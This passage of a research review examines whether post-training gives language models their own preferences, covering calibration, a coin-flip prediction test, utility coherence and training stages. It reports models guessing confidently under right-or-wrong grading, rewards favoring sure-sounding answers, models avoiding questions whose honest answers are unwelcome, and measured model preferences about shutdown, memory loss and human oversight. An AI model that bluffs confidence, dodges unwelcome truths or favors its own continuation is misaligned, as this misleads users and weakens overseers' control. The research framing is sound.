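Coffee has overtaken tea without any reward for coffee. A reversal in the first word of an answer is therefore not enough to show that training changed the ranking, so researchers need to compare the probabilities of whole answers.

Sharpening does not always help, either. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than the 11.1% from always taking the most likely token. Across the AIME problems, the share of replies with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. According to the paper's subtitle, reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make", which would be a change of direction rather than sharpening.

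### Following the reward

In the chest game, reward training made hedging networks more decisive. The networks already leaned toward the better option in all three situations, so a lower temperature would also have moved every probability in the same direction, though by different amounts. A temperature that lowers a 22% chance of switching to 10% would raise a 56% chance only to about 60%, whereas reward training raised it to 77%. The experiment therefore shows more than uniform sharpening, but it doesn't show reward reversing which option the networks preferred.

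The film quote that Clay and colleagues rewarded looks like a clearer change of direction, because the researchers chose it. But the base model already gave the quote 3.5% of the time, which is high for a complete sentence, so it could already have been the model's most likely reply. The wedding parties fit the reward for positive sentiment very well, but they are an anecdote about one model.

Even a true reversal can happen by chance, as in the runs by GX-Chen and colleagues that settled on the less favored of two equally rewarded numbers. A convincing test would be to train several copies of one base model with a reward for tea and several with a reward for coffee, then check whether whole answers follow the reward on prompts where the base model leaned the other way. If they did, lower temperature, typicality bias and chance would be poor explanations. The selection view could still explain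 the result, because rewarding coffee also makes author B more probable, so researchers would need to check for author B's spelling as well.

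## Do trained models bend their predictions toward what they prefer?

A model that has come to prefer tea might show that preference in its predictions as well as its choices. Suppose someone else is about to toss a coin to decide the drinks. Preferring tea is no reason to expect heads or tails, so if the model gives a higher probability to whichever side brings tea, its preference has distorted its forecast. This distortion can be hard to identify because training can also make forecasts worse for reasons unrelated to any preference.

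### Why predictors end up calibrated

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why next-token training tends to produce calibration. Suppose that a model gives 80% to the likelier of two answers on many questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

−0.6 log₂ 0.8 − 0.4 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.12 bits

and lowering the 80% to 60% would cut this to 0.97 bits. In general, take all the outputs to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that, at s = 1, the penalty changes at a rate equal to the gap between the total probability the model gives those outputs and how often they really occur. While there is a gap, a simple adjustment would lower the penalty, and a flexible enough network should learn to make it.

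A chooser that earns a point for each right answer has no such reason to be calibrated, because hedging lowers its reward, as in the chest game. If one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, giving each at its true rate would make the chooser right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the likelier one. A model that always gives the likelier answer is badly calibrated even if it has no preference between them, so overconfidence alone is not evidence that a model bends its predictions toward outcomes it prefers.

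### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's base models multiple-choice questions with lettered answers and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model gave that option too little probability. A base model's predictions can therefore be skewed without any reward training.

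Anthropic's models looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a 99% probability for one of two answers becomes 86%. Temperature never affects which answer is likelier, so the fix suggests that RLHF had mostly made the models overconfident in answers they already rated likelier. If RLHF had raised the probability of favored answers whether or not they were right, a single temperature would probably not have been enough. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not fix.

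OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the finding widely known. It plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show which part caused the decline.

Later studies found the same problem in models trained with DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares four methods and finds that DPO had the worst calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that a Llama model had a calibration error of 25.2% on medical questions after SFT and DPO, and that using pre-trained models reduced the error to 5.4%. Basic DPO lacks the feedback loop that the creation view depends on, so calibration can suffer without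 that loop.

A single temperature does not always restore a model's calibration. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that using a separate temperature for each token improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Right-or-wrong grading encourages such guesses. A guess with probability c of being right scores c points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so even a random date has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of grading.

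They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model to test it.

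Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did train models with two different rewards. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO without a KL penalty. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the other, the model also had to state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1, and the reward was

C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

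p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.40. An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing from giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

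| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: correct | Other tasks: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

These errors are in the confidence that the models stated in their replies. The base model did very badly on this measure, so earlier findings that base models are well calibrated apply to their token probabilities, not to the confidence they state.

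The right-or-wrong reward doesn't seem to have improved the model's confidence estimates, even on HotpotQA, where its calibration error fell. The model was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other tasks, it was wrong 46% of the time and had an error of 0.46. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would get exactly these results. The error fell on HotpotQA because the model's answers improved, and it rose on the other tasks, where they hardly improved.

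This model's token probabilities still contained some information about its mistakes. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model gave the tokens of the right answer a higher probability 72% of the time, although these probabilities were far too high overall. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing the two answers.

Both trained models started from the same base model and used the same questions and algorithm. Reward training therefore does not have to worsen calibration, and the choice of reward matters a great deal. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was only 0.006 higher than the base model's after two passes of GRPO with a reward for agreeing with users. That difference could easily be chance, though longer training might have a larger effect.

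Rewards based on human preferences can directly discourage expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plainly worded answers, 0.82 to emphatic answers, and −1.86 to answers that expressed uncertainty. Training on such scores rewards a language model for sounding sure, whether or not it has a good forecast.

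Damani and colleagues' result also makes calibration a poor test of whether a model is still only a predictor. Their best-calibrated model learned to state accurate probabilities because doing so earned reward, and in that sense its forecasts were choices.

### What a token's probability means after training

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) raise a more basic objection to comparing calibration before and after post-training, which is that the same number means different things in the two models. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A base model completing a sentence about the coin should reproduce how often people write "heads" in such sentences, which may not be 60%. A model that has to predict the next toss should answer "heads" every time, and a model asked for the probability should write "60%".

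Post-training mostly teaches models to answer questions. According to Wagner and Abend, a token's probability then shows what the model will answer, not how likely the answer is to be true, so what researchers call a calibration failure is "a category error". They recommend asking models to state probabilities in words or numbers. They admit that models often do this badly but think training can improve it. Damani and colleagues' experiment supports this.

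If Wagner and Abend are right, the probabilities that GPT-4 and Anthropic's early models gave to answer letters were no longer forecasts after post-training, but something closer to a rule for answering. In that case, the results don't show that post-training damaged the models' judgment. The change fits the idea that post-training turns a predictor into a chooser, but the model may only be choosing the answer that seems right. To find out whether preferences distort its forecasts, researchers have to look at cases where the outcome the model prefers isn't the most likely one.

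### Acting as a survey respondent

Researchers can use surveys to compare what a model says people think with what it says when playing those people. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey of Americans. They used two methods. In emulation, the model answered an interviewer in its own words as a member of the public, and another language model matched each reply to one of the four survey options. In estimation, the model stated what percentage of people would pick each option. The researchers applied both methods to the public as a whole and to six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

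The table gives the average error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey:

| Model | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.6% | 21.3% | 26.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 27.8% | 28.5% | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 22.3% | 18.5% | 27.4% | 42.7% |

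Post-training made the models much worse at producing a realistic spread of answers, but two of the three became better at stating what the real spread was among people. So the models had not lost the information about what people think. As Wagner and Abend's argument implies, a post-trained model's own answers were a poor guide to what it could report about the public.

The base models' advantage in emulation is less impressive than it looks, because their error was about the same as the 27.1% that would come from giving each option a quarter of the answers. But they did clearly better than equal shares on a second measure, which gives credit for answers close to the right one on the scale.

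The base models made the differences between groups about 70% as large as in the survey, and the post-trained models made them about twice as large. The post-trained models portrayed the groups as stereotypes. If post-training had pulled every answer toward a single opinion that the model favored, the groups should have become more alike.

Grief-Albert and colleagues draw on the persona selection model to suggest that a post-trained model asked to play a Republican, for example, plays the Assistant playing a Republican, and that passing every role through one character reduces the variety. They accept that a general loss of entropy could explain the result without any personas, although running the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 was not enough to restore the variety. The base and post-trained models also received different prompts, because a base model needs an interview to continue,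 while a post-trained model can follow an instruction to play a part.

### A coin flip with something at stake

Marks and colleagues devised a much more direct test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin and asks for one of two tasks depending on the result. The task for heads is to find the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and the task for tails is to write a program that calculates how much poison to release into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message stops just before the user reports the result. The model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", 1% to "tails" and the rest to other continuations.

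The user flips the coin and reports how it landed, so a good forecast would give the two outcomes close to equal odds, whatever the tasks are. Wagner and Abend's objection is weaker here than for exam questions, because nobody has asked the model for an answer. The model is continuing the user's sentence, as a base model would, and post-training seldom covers that.

The researchers made 50 versions of the message from five tasks that the model liked and five that it disliked. Each of the 25 pairs appeared twice, once with the liked task on heads and once with it on tails. This swap matters because language models tend to favor "heads" even when a prompt describes the coin as fair, as Wagner and Abend note. Of the total probability it gave to "heads" and "tails", Claude Sonnet 4.5 put much more on the side with the liked task across these versions, while its base model typically put about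 50% on each side.

Sharpening cannot explain this difference. An even split stays even at any temperature, and sharpening a slight lean toward "heads" would favor the disliked task in half of the versions. Post-training must have shifted the model's predictions in a direction that depended on which task was tied to each side of the coin.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **The network has preferences.** It may have taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's, and these affect whatever it writes. This is the explanation closest to the creation view.
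- **The network expects things to go the Assistant's way.** It may still be predicting text, but post-training has taught it to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.
- **The Assistant's traits leak.** Post-training may have strengthened those traits in everything the network writes, including the words of other characters such as the user. The preferences would still be the Assistant's, as the selection view holds.

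They don't think the result does much to decide between these explanations.

All three explanations assume that the model's preference between the two tasks is what matters, but it may not be, because every version of the message paired a harmless task with a dangerous one. The tasks came from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which lists examples of those the model ranked highest and lowest. The five it liked are harmless, such as inventing a card game that teaches multiplication. The five it disliked are all severely harmful: making nerve agents, poisoning a water supply, attacking power grids with hijacked devices, releasing an engineered virus and planning a terrorist attack.

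Avoidance of harmful text could produce the same result. If the coin lands tails, instructions for poisoning a city become a more likely continuation, and post-training may have made the model less likely to predict any word that leads to them. The same model refused to continue the anthrax document, which shows that it avoids such material outside conversations too. With the coin, the model would have to avoid the harmful text one step ahead, since the word "tails" is harmless and the Assistant could still refuse the task. But this explanation would not require the model to like dice problems, or to prefer any harmless task to another.

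A coin flip between two harmless tasks, one the model likes and one it ranks low, would help to separate these possibilities. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked only 70.2% of harmless tasks above opting out, meaning doing nothing or ending the conversation, so there are many low-ranked harmless tasks to use. If the model's predictions still leaned toward the task it likes, avoidance of harmful text could not be the reason.

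An even split would be harder to interpret, because the model's preferences among harmless tasks may be too weak to detect. Anthropic reports a weak preference for easier tasks and no consistent preference for any topic. Researchers would therefore need many pairs of tasks, and should check whether predictions lean more toward the preferred task when the two tasks are further apart in the model's ranking.

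Another version of the test could keep the stakes high without making harmful text more likely. The coin could decide whether a donor pays for a vaccination program, with the same dice problem following either result. If the model is only avoiding harmful text, it should split evenly between the two sides, but if it has a preference about what happens in the world, it should lean toward the side that pays for the vaccines. Researchers should also test the base model, since people may write more stories in which the donor pays, which could produce the same lean.

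## Are preferences more consistent after training than before?

The coin-flip test relies on a ranking of tasks from most to least preferred. Researchers usually build such rankings from many choices between two options, and they can do the same with a base model. If post-training gives a model preferences of its own, its choices should fit a single ranking better than the base model's do, and that ranking should change less when researchers ask in a different way.

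### From paired choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes labeled A and B, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as varying at random around an average. In each comparison, the outcome with the higher value at that moment wins. If the values follow bell curves with averages μ and variances σ², then

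P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An algorithm looks for the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every variance is 1. If a base model picks tea over coffee 62% of the time, its utility for tea is 0.43 higher than for coffee. If it picks coffee over water 70% of the time, its utility for coffee is 0.74 higher than for water. Its utility for tea is then 1.17 higher than for water, and the formula predicts that it will pick tea over water 80% of the time. Researchers can check that prediction against choices they left out of the fit.

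Here, a model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts its choices well and there are few cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. They are stable if the utilities stay the same when the wording, language or setting changes. A model could be coherent but unstable if, for example, it always ranked tea first in English and coffee first in French.

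### One ranking from two authors

A mixture of authors can look coherent too. Suppose that authors A and B, who write 60% and 40% of the answers, also have views about water:

| Choice | Author A | Author B | Base model | Predicted by one set of utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea over coffee | 90% | 20% | 62% | 62% |
| Coffee over water | 58% | 88% | 70% | 70% |
| Tea over water | 93% | 64% | 81% | 80% |

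The utilities fitted to the first two rows predict the third row to within two points. Mazeika and colleagues score a fit by how often the utilities correctly predict which option the model picks more often, and this fit would get a perfect score. Repeating the experiment would also give the same frequencies. Yet the ranking doesn't describe any particular author's preferences, since author B prefers coffee to tea.

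Researchers can't detect the second author by counting cycles either. If they ask each of the three questions once, in separate conversations, the base model's answers form a cycle 17% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would cut this to 0.2% without any training. If the model answered only as author A, the rate would fall from 17% to 8%. A fall in cycles is therefore consistent with the selection view, the creation view and plain sharpening.

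Asking two questions in one conversation can show whether the first answer predicts the second, which studies that ask every question in a new conversation cannot show. This base model picks coffee over water 62% of the time after picking tea over coffee, and 83% of the time after picking coffee over tea, because the first answer is evidence about who is writing. A single chooser with fresh random variation on each question would pick coffee over water 70% of the time in both cases.

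Some mixtures of rankings can be detected from separate choices. Suppose a language model picks tea over coffee and coffee over water more often than not. Any Thurstonian model with equal variances then implies that it should pick tea over water at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that seven open-weight models broke this rule too often for random variation around one ranking to explain. In a test about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete.

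Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several rankings, which often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.57 for human respondents. Several rankings do not always mean several sets of values, though they resemble a base model's mixture of authors. The same method found 4.86 rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities had more people, which authors seldom disagree about. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, Denver came third in two of the rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The tea example, which obeys the rule, also shows that finding one good ranking is not always evidence of a single chooser.

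### Larger models make more coherent choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models' preferences among 500 outcomes. Larger models' choices fit a set of utilities better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of choices formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabeled the options or placed them after long software engineering records.

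When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This links the ranking to another kind of choice, although Zhou and Ackerman found that similar rankings barely affected how well models worked for a prize.

These results do not show what post-training contributes, because the models that Mazeika and colleagues list for most experiments are all chat or instruct versions, not base models. The larger models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers suspect comes from overlapping pre-training data. If so, much of the ranking might already exist before post-training, but only a test of base models could settle that.

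The same method also produces utilities for characters a model plays. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. These represented preferences were orderly enough to separate politicians by their views. A coherent set of utilities can therefore describe either a role or a model's own preferences.

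In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to match the votes of a simulated citizen assembly, in which six citizens voted on each question. They used only SFT, which trains by imitation without any reward, and the model's agreement with the majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

All these questions are hypothetical, so a model never has to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked a professional task from the GDPval benchmark and began the work, and the researchers cut it off without warning after 300 tokens.

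More capable models again had fewer cycles. They also had stronger preferences, meaning that their estimated chances of picking one option over another were further from 50%. The models ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, enough to reduce an even chance of being chosen to about 14%.

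Nearly all the models most often chose what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. The researchers wrote these by letting models generate text freely and then working backwards to questions that would elicit similar text. The choice may reflect something like enjoyment, but it may also arise because the answers are texts that models readily produce anyway, and a base model might favor the questions for the same reason. Wang and colleagues argue that this preference and several others have no obvious source in the rewards of post-training. Preferences that reward did not create could have come from the base model, which makes a comparison with base models more important.

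### Base models and tuned models compared

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, made this comparison with older models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their 8,000 questions covered more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They measured how much a model's probabilities for supporting or opposing something changed between related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. On their scale, 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal.

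| Inconsistency within a topic | Average | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The base models were generally more consistent than their tuned versions, both within topics and across paraphrases of the same question. The one exception was Llama 3, whose tuned version was more consistent across paraphrases. Its consistency also varied much more from topic to topic. It never changed its answers on women's rights but changed them a great deal on euthanasia, as people did.

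The measure favors models that hedge, which weakens this apparent evidence against the creation view. A model that gives 50% to each side of every question would score a perfect 0. Suppose a base model gives "yes" 55% for one wording and 45% for another. Its more likely answer has reversed, but the measure shows little change. At a temperature of 0.1, the same model would give 88% and 12% and look far less consistent, although it would rank the answers the same way. The comparison with people has a similar problem. Each person had to give a definite answer, so someone who was almost undecided could appear to change sides completely. Moore and colleagues' results therefore count against the claim that tuned models always give steadier answers, but they don't show that base models have firmer values.

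A more recent comparison of factual beliefs points the other way. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to read from a network's internal state whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They put pairs of statements into sentences of the form "Given x, P". A belief P counts as stable to the extent that the classifier's probability for it stays above a threshold across all the statements x that the model does not reject. A model that believes Oslo is in Norway but hasn't ruled out that it is in Sweden may hold the first belief less stably.

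Dies and colleagues tested 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Among statements that both versions believed, average stability was higher in the tuned version in 28 of 36 comparisons. The size of the difference varied widely, and in some comparisons the base model was more stable. The 36 comparisons are not independent, because the models came from four families and were tested on the same three sets of statements. The study also measured the stability of beliefs, and a model with more stable beliefs does not necessarily have more stable preferences.

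### Why a fair test is difficult

Dies and colleagues also had a simulated user repeatedly dispute the models' answers. Among tuned models, less stable beliefs moved more under this pressure in 30 of 36 cases, while the effect was closer to zero in base models. But the tuned models received an ordinary conversation, and the base models received a plain-text transcript. Dies and colleagues point out that the test suits models trained to follow instructions, so the format may explain the weaker effect in base models.

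When a preference question ends with a request to answer only "A" or "B", a base model may write another question instead of answering, as if the text were a worksheet. Researchers can partly avoid this by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters, but those probabilities may have little to do with the options the letters stand for.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that all but one of the open-weight models it tested favored the option listed first to some degree. (Its "base models" include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a base model in the usual sense.) Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the results but also hides real preferences. If a model answers "A" on 80% of questions regardless of the options, and picks tea on 62% of the rest, it chooses tea only 52% of the time on average.

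Mazeika and colleagues argue that a tuned model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference between the options, because counting those answers as ties made the utilities predict its other choices better. In a base model, the same pattern could just mean that the model isn't treating the letters as labels for the options.

A base model's answers also depend on who the prompt suggests is speaking. Researchers can show the model the format by including a few answered examples, but those examples also provide information about the speaker. Two earlier answers of "tea" raise the probability of tea from 62% to 88%, while two of "coffee" lower it to 22%. Leaving out the examples can also affect the answers, because the model may then ignore the format or continue the prompt as some other kind of document.

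A fair comparison would test the base model with several prompts, including one that describes the Assistant. If that prompt led the base model to make much the same choices as the tuned model, and to make them just as consistently, the result would support the selection view. If no prompt had this effect, the creation view would look stronger, though researchers could never be sure they had tried the right prompt.

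### How much depends on the way researchers ask

Studies disagree about how coherent the preferences of post-trained models are. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off and found a significant link between the intensity of a scenario and the model's choices in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found contradictions that don't show up when models simply choose between two options. For example, a model might rank a large pay rise above a small one but be more willing to give up a holiday for the small one.

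Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tried to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the method. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. Each model faced five methods, or instruments:

- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of its own coming choice
- an exchange rate between outcomes
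- a game in which winning the most points carries a cost that grows in numbered steps
- the same game with the cost described in words

Hung repeated every combination of model, instrument and outcome five times and put the scores on a common scale. Three models had too many missing scores to include in the main analysis, which left five. The variation in their scores divided up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
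| --- | --- |
| Outcomes that score high or low for all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Instruments that rank the outcomes differently for all models | 29.7% |
| Models that rank the outcomes differently on all instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the instrument | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

The study's well-known figure of 87.6% is the share of the differences between models that depends on the instrument. It comes from the unrounded values in two of these rows: 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279). In 200 simulated datasets in which the instrument had no effect, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the actual data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% after leaving out any one model, any one instrument, or four outcomes that fit the verbal scale poorly.

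Rankings from paired choices and from predictions of those choices were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. The numbered and verbal point games also gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.86. But paired choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numbered game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung wrote part of the verbal game's wording, and a scale reversed by mistake could explain the −0.29 but not the 0.01.

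The 87.6% excludes anything the models have in common, so it does not mean that most of a model's preferences are produced by the question. These five models were similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 when Hung averaged over instruments. The figure also doesn't show how much the results varied between outcomes. Differences in how models rated human oversight were consistent across instruments, with a reliability of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. For weight deletion, loss of memory, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation, the reliability was zero. Over all 15 outcomes it was 0.35, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

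This matters when comparing base and tuned models, because asking them in different formats could change the ranking even if training had not. Hung also tested two models with the same base weights, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Hermes 3, asking both in the same ways. Their rankings had a correlation of just 0.05, while Llama's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with that of DeepSeek's model, which shares no weights with it. At first sight, this suggests that post-training determines preferences and the base model hardly matters.

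The data are too poor to support that conclusion. Only 37.1% of Hermes's answers were usable, because many were malformed or ran into the length limit, and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower. Noise alone can produce correlations this low. If only a fifth of the variation in Hermes's scores were real and Llama's scores had no noise, a true correlation of 0.60 would be measured as about 0.27 (0.60 × √0.2). Missing answers could distort the ranking further, since the instruments rank outcomes differently and Hermes lost more answers on some than on others. With only 15 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 would be wide even if the data were complete, running from about −0.47 to 0.55 by the standard formula. Hung accepts that noise could explain the result and suggests running the pair again with a higher length limit.

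Even a better measurement would compare two post-trained models with each other. If they still disagreed, that would show that different post-training can produce different rankings from the same base model, but not whether either ranking is more coherent than the base model's.

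## Which stage of training sets the preferences?

Comparing a finished chatbot only with its base model doesn't show which stage of post-training set its preferences. If the model already has those preferences when supervised fine-tuning ends, then learning from the outcomes of its own outputs did not make it a chooser.

Different stages of training could also form different parts of a preference. One stage might increase how often a model picks tea on average. Another might make its choices follow a steady pattern, and a third might make them hold up when a user argues for coffee or asks about something new. Researchers have measured all three from stage to stage, and the results differ.

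### The average answer

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four base models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and repeated them throughout post-training. GPT-4o rated each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed the answers early and by a lot. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and replies, its share of supportive replies rose by 15 points instead. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive, so each model moved toward the text it imitated.

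The researchers then continued training with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF), DPO, or SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). On immigration, these cut the neutral share by 10, 12 and 17 points, respectively. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since on climate change PPO cut the neutral share by 18 points and SimPO by 24. But none of these changes was as large as the 38-point change from SFT.

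This may be because the better and worse replies in the standard comparison datasets mostly differ in style and take much the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 artificial pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive reply counted as better, DPO shifted support on immigration by 53 points. PPO shifted it by at most 2 points, whichever side the pairs favored.

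The PPO result is better evidence about the KL penalty than about reinforcement. At the optimum, a reward gap of 0.8β, where β is the penalty's coefficient, would be enough to raise support from 40% to 60%. The reward gap under PPO must have been much smaller, or training must have stopped far short of the optimum. Weaker penalties did produce larger shifts.

Reward models can also inherit some of their values from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favor "agency" and those built on Gemma favor "communion", two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values. The difference remained when both learned from the same human comparisons in the same way.

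### Five orders of training

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and built training sets in which one group supplied from 0% to 100% of the answers. They then trained three base models with SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, or SFT followed by both in either order.

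A pure forecaster trained on 70% Democratic answers should side with Democrats 70% of the time. All five training routes, including SFT alone, overshot their mixtures. The overshoot remained when the researchers used each model's full probabilities instead of only its likeliest answer, which would produce an overshoot automatically. Going beyond the frequencies in the data looks like a mark of a chooser, but it did not require reinforcement here, and the two routes that ended with GRPO overshot least. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their answers followed the mixture closely.

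The methods also differed in how well they could undo a preference. Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of a Llama model that sided with Democrats at rates ranging from 0% to 99%, then trained each further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even split when the new mixture was somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started. Some models never reached an even split with GRPO, whatever the mixture. Those models' attempts were probably too alike to give GRPO a training signal, as in the chest game.

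Commercial models show a similar dependence on imitation. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pre-training. The SFT-only and released models behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and a sample of real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this and don't extend the claim to other model families.

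### Agreeing with the user

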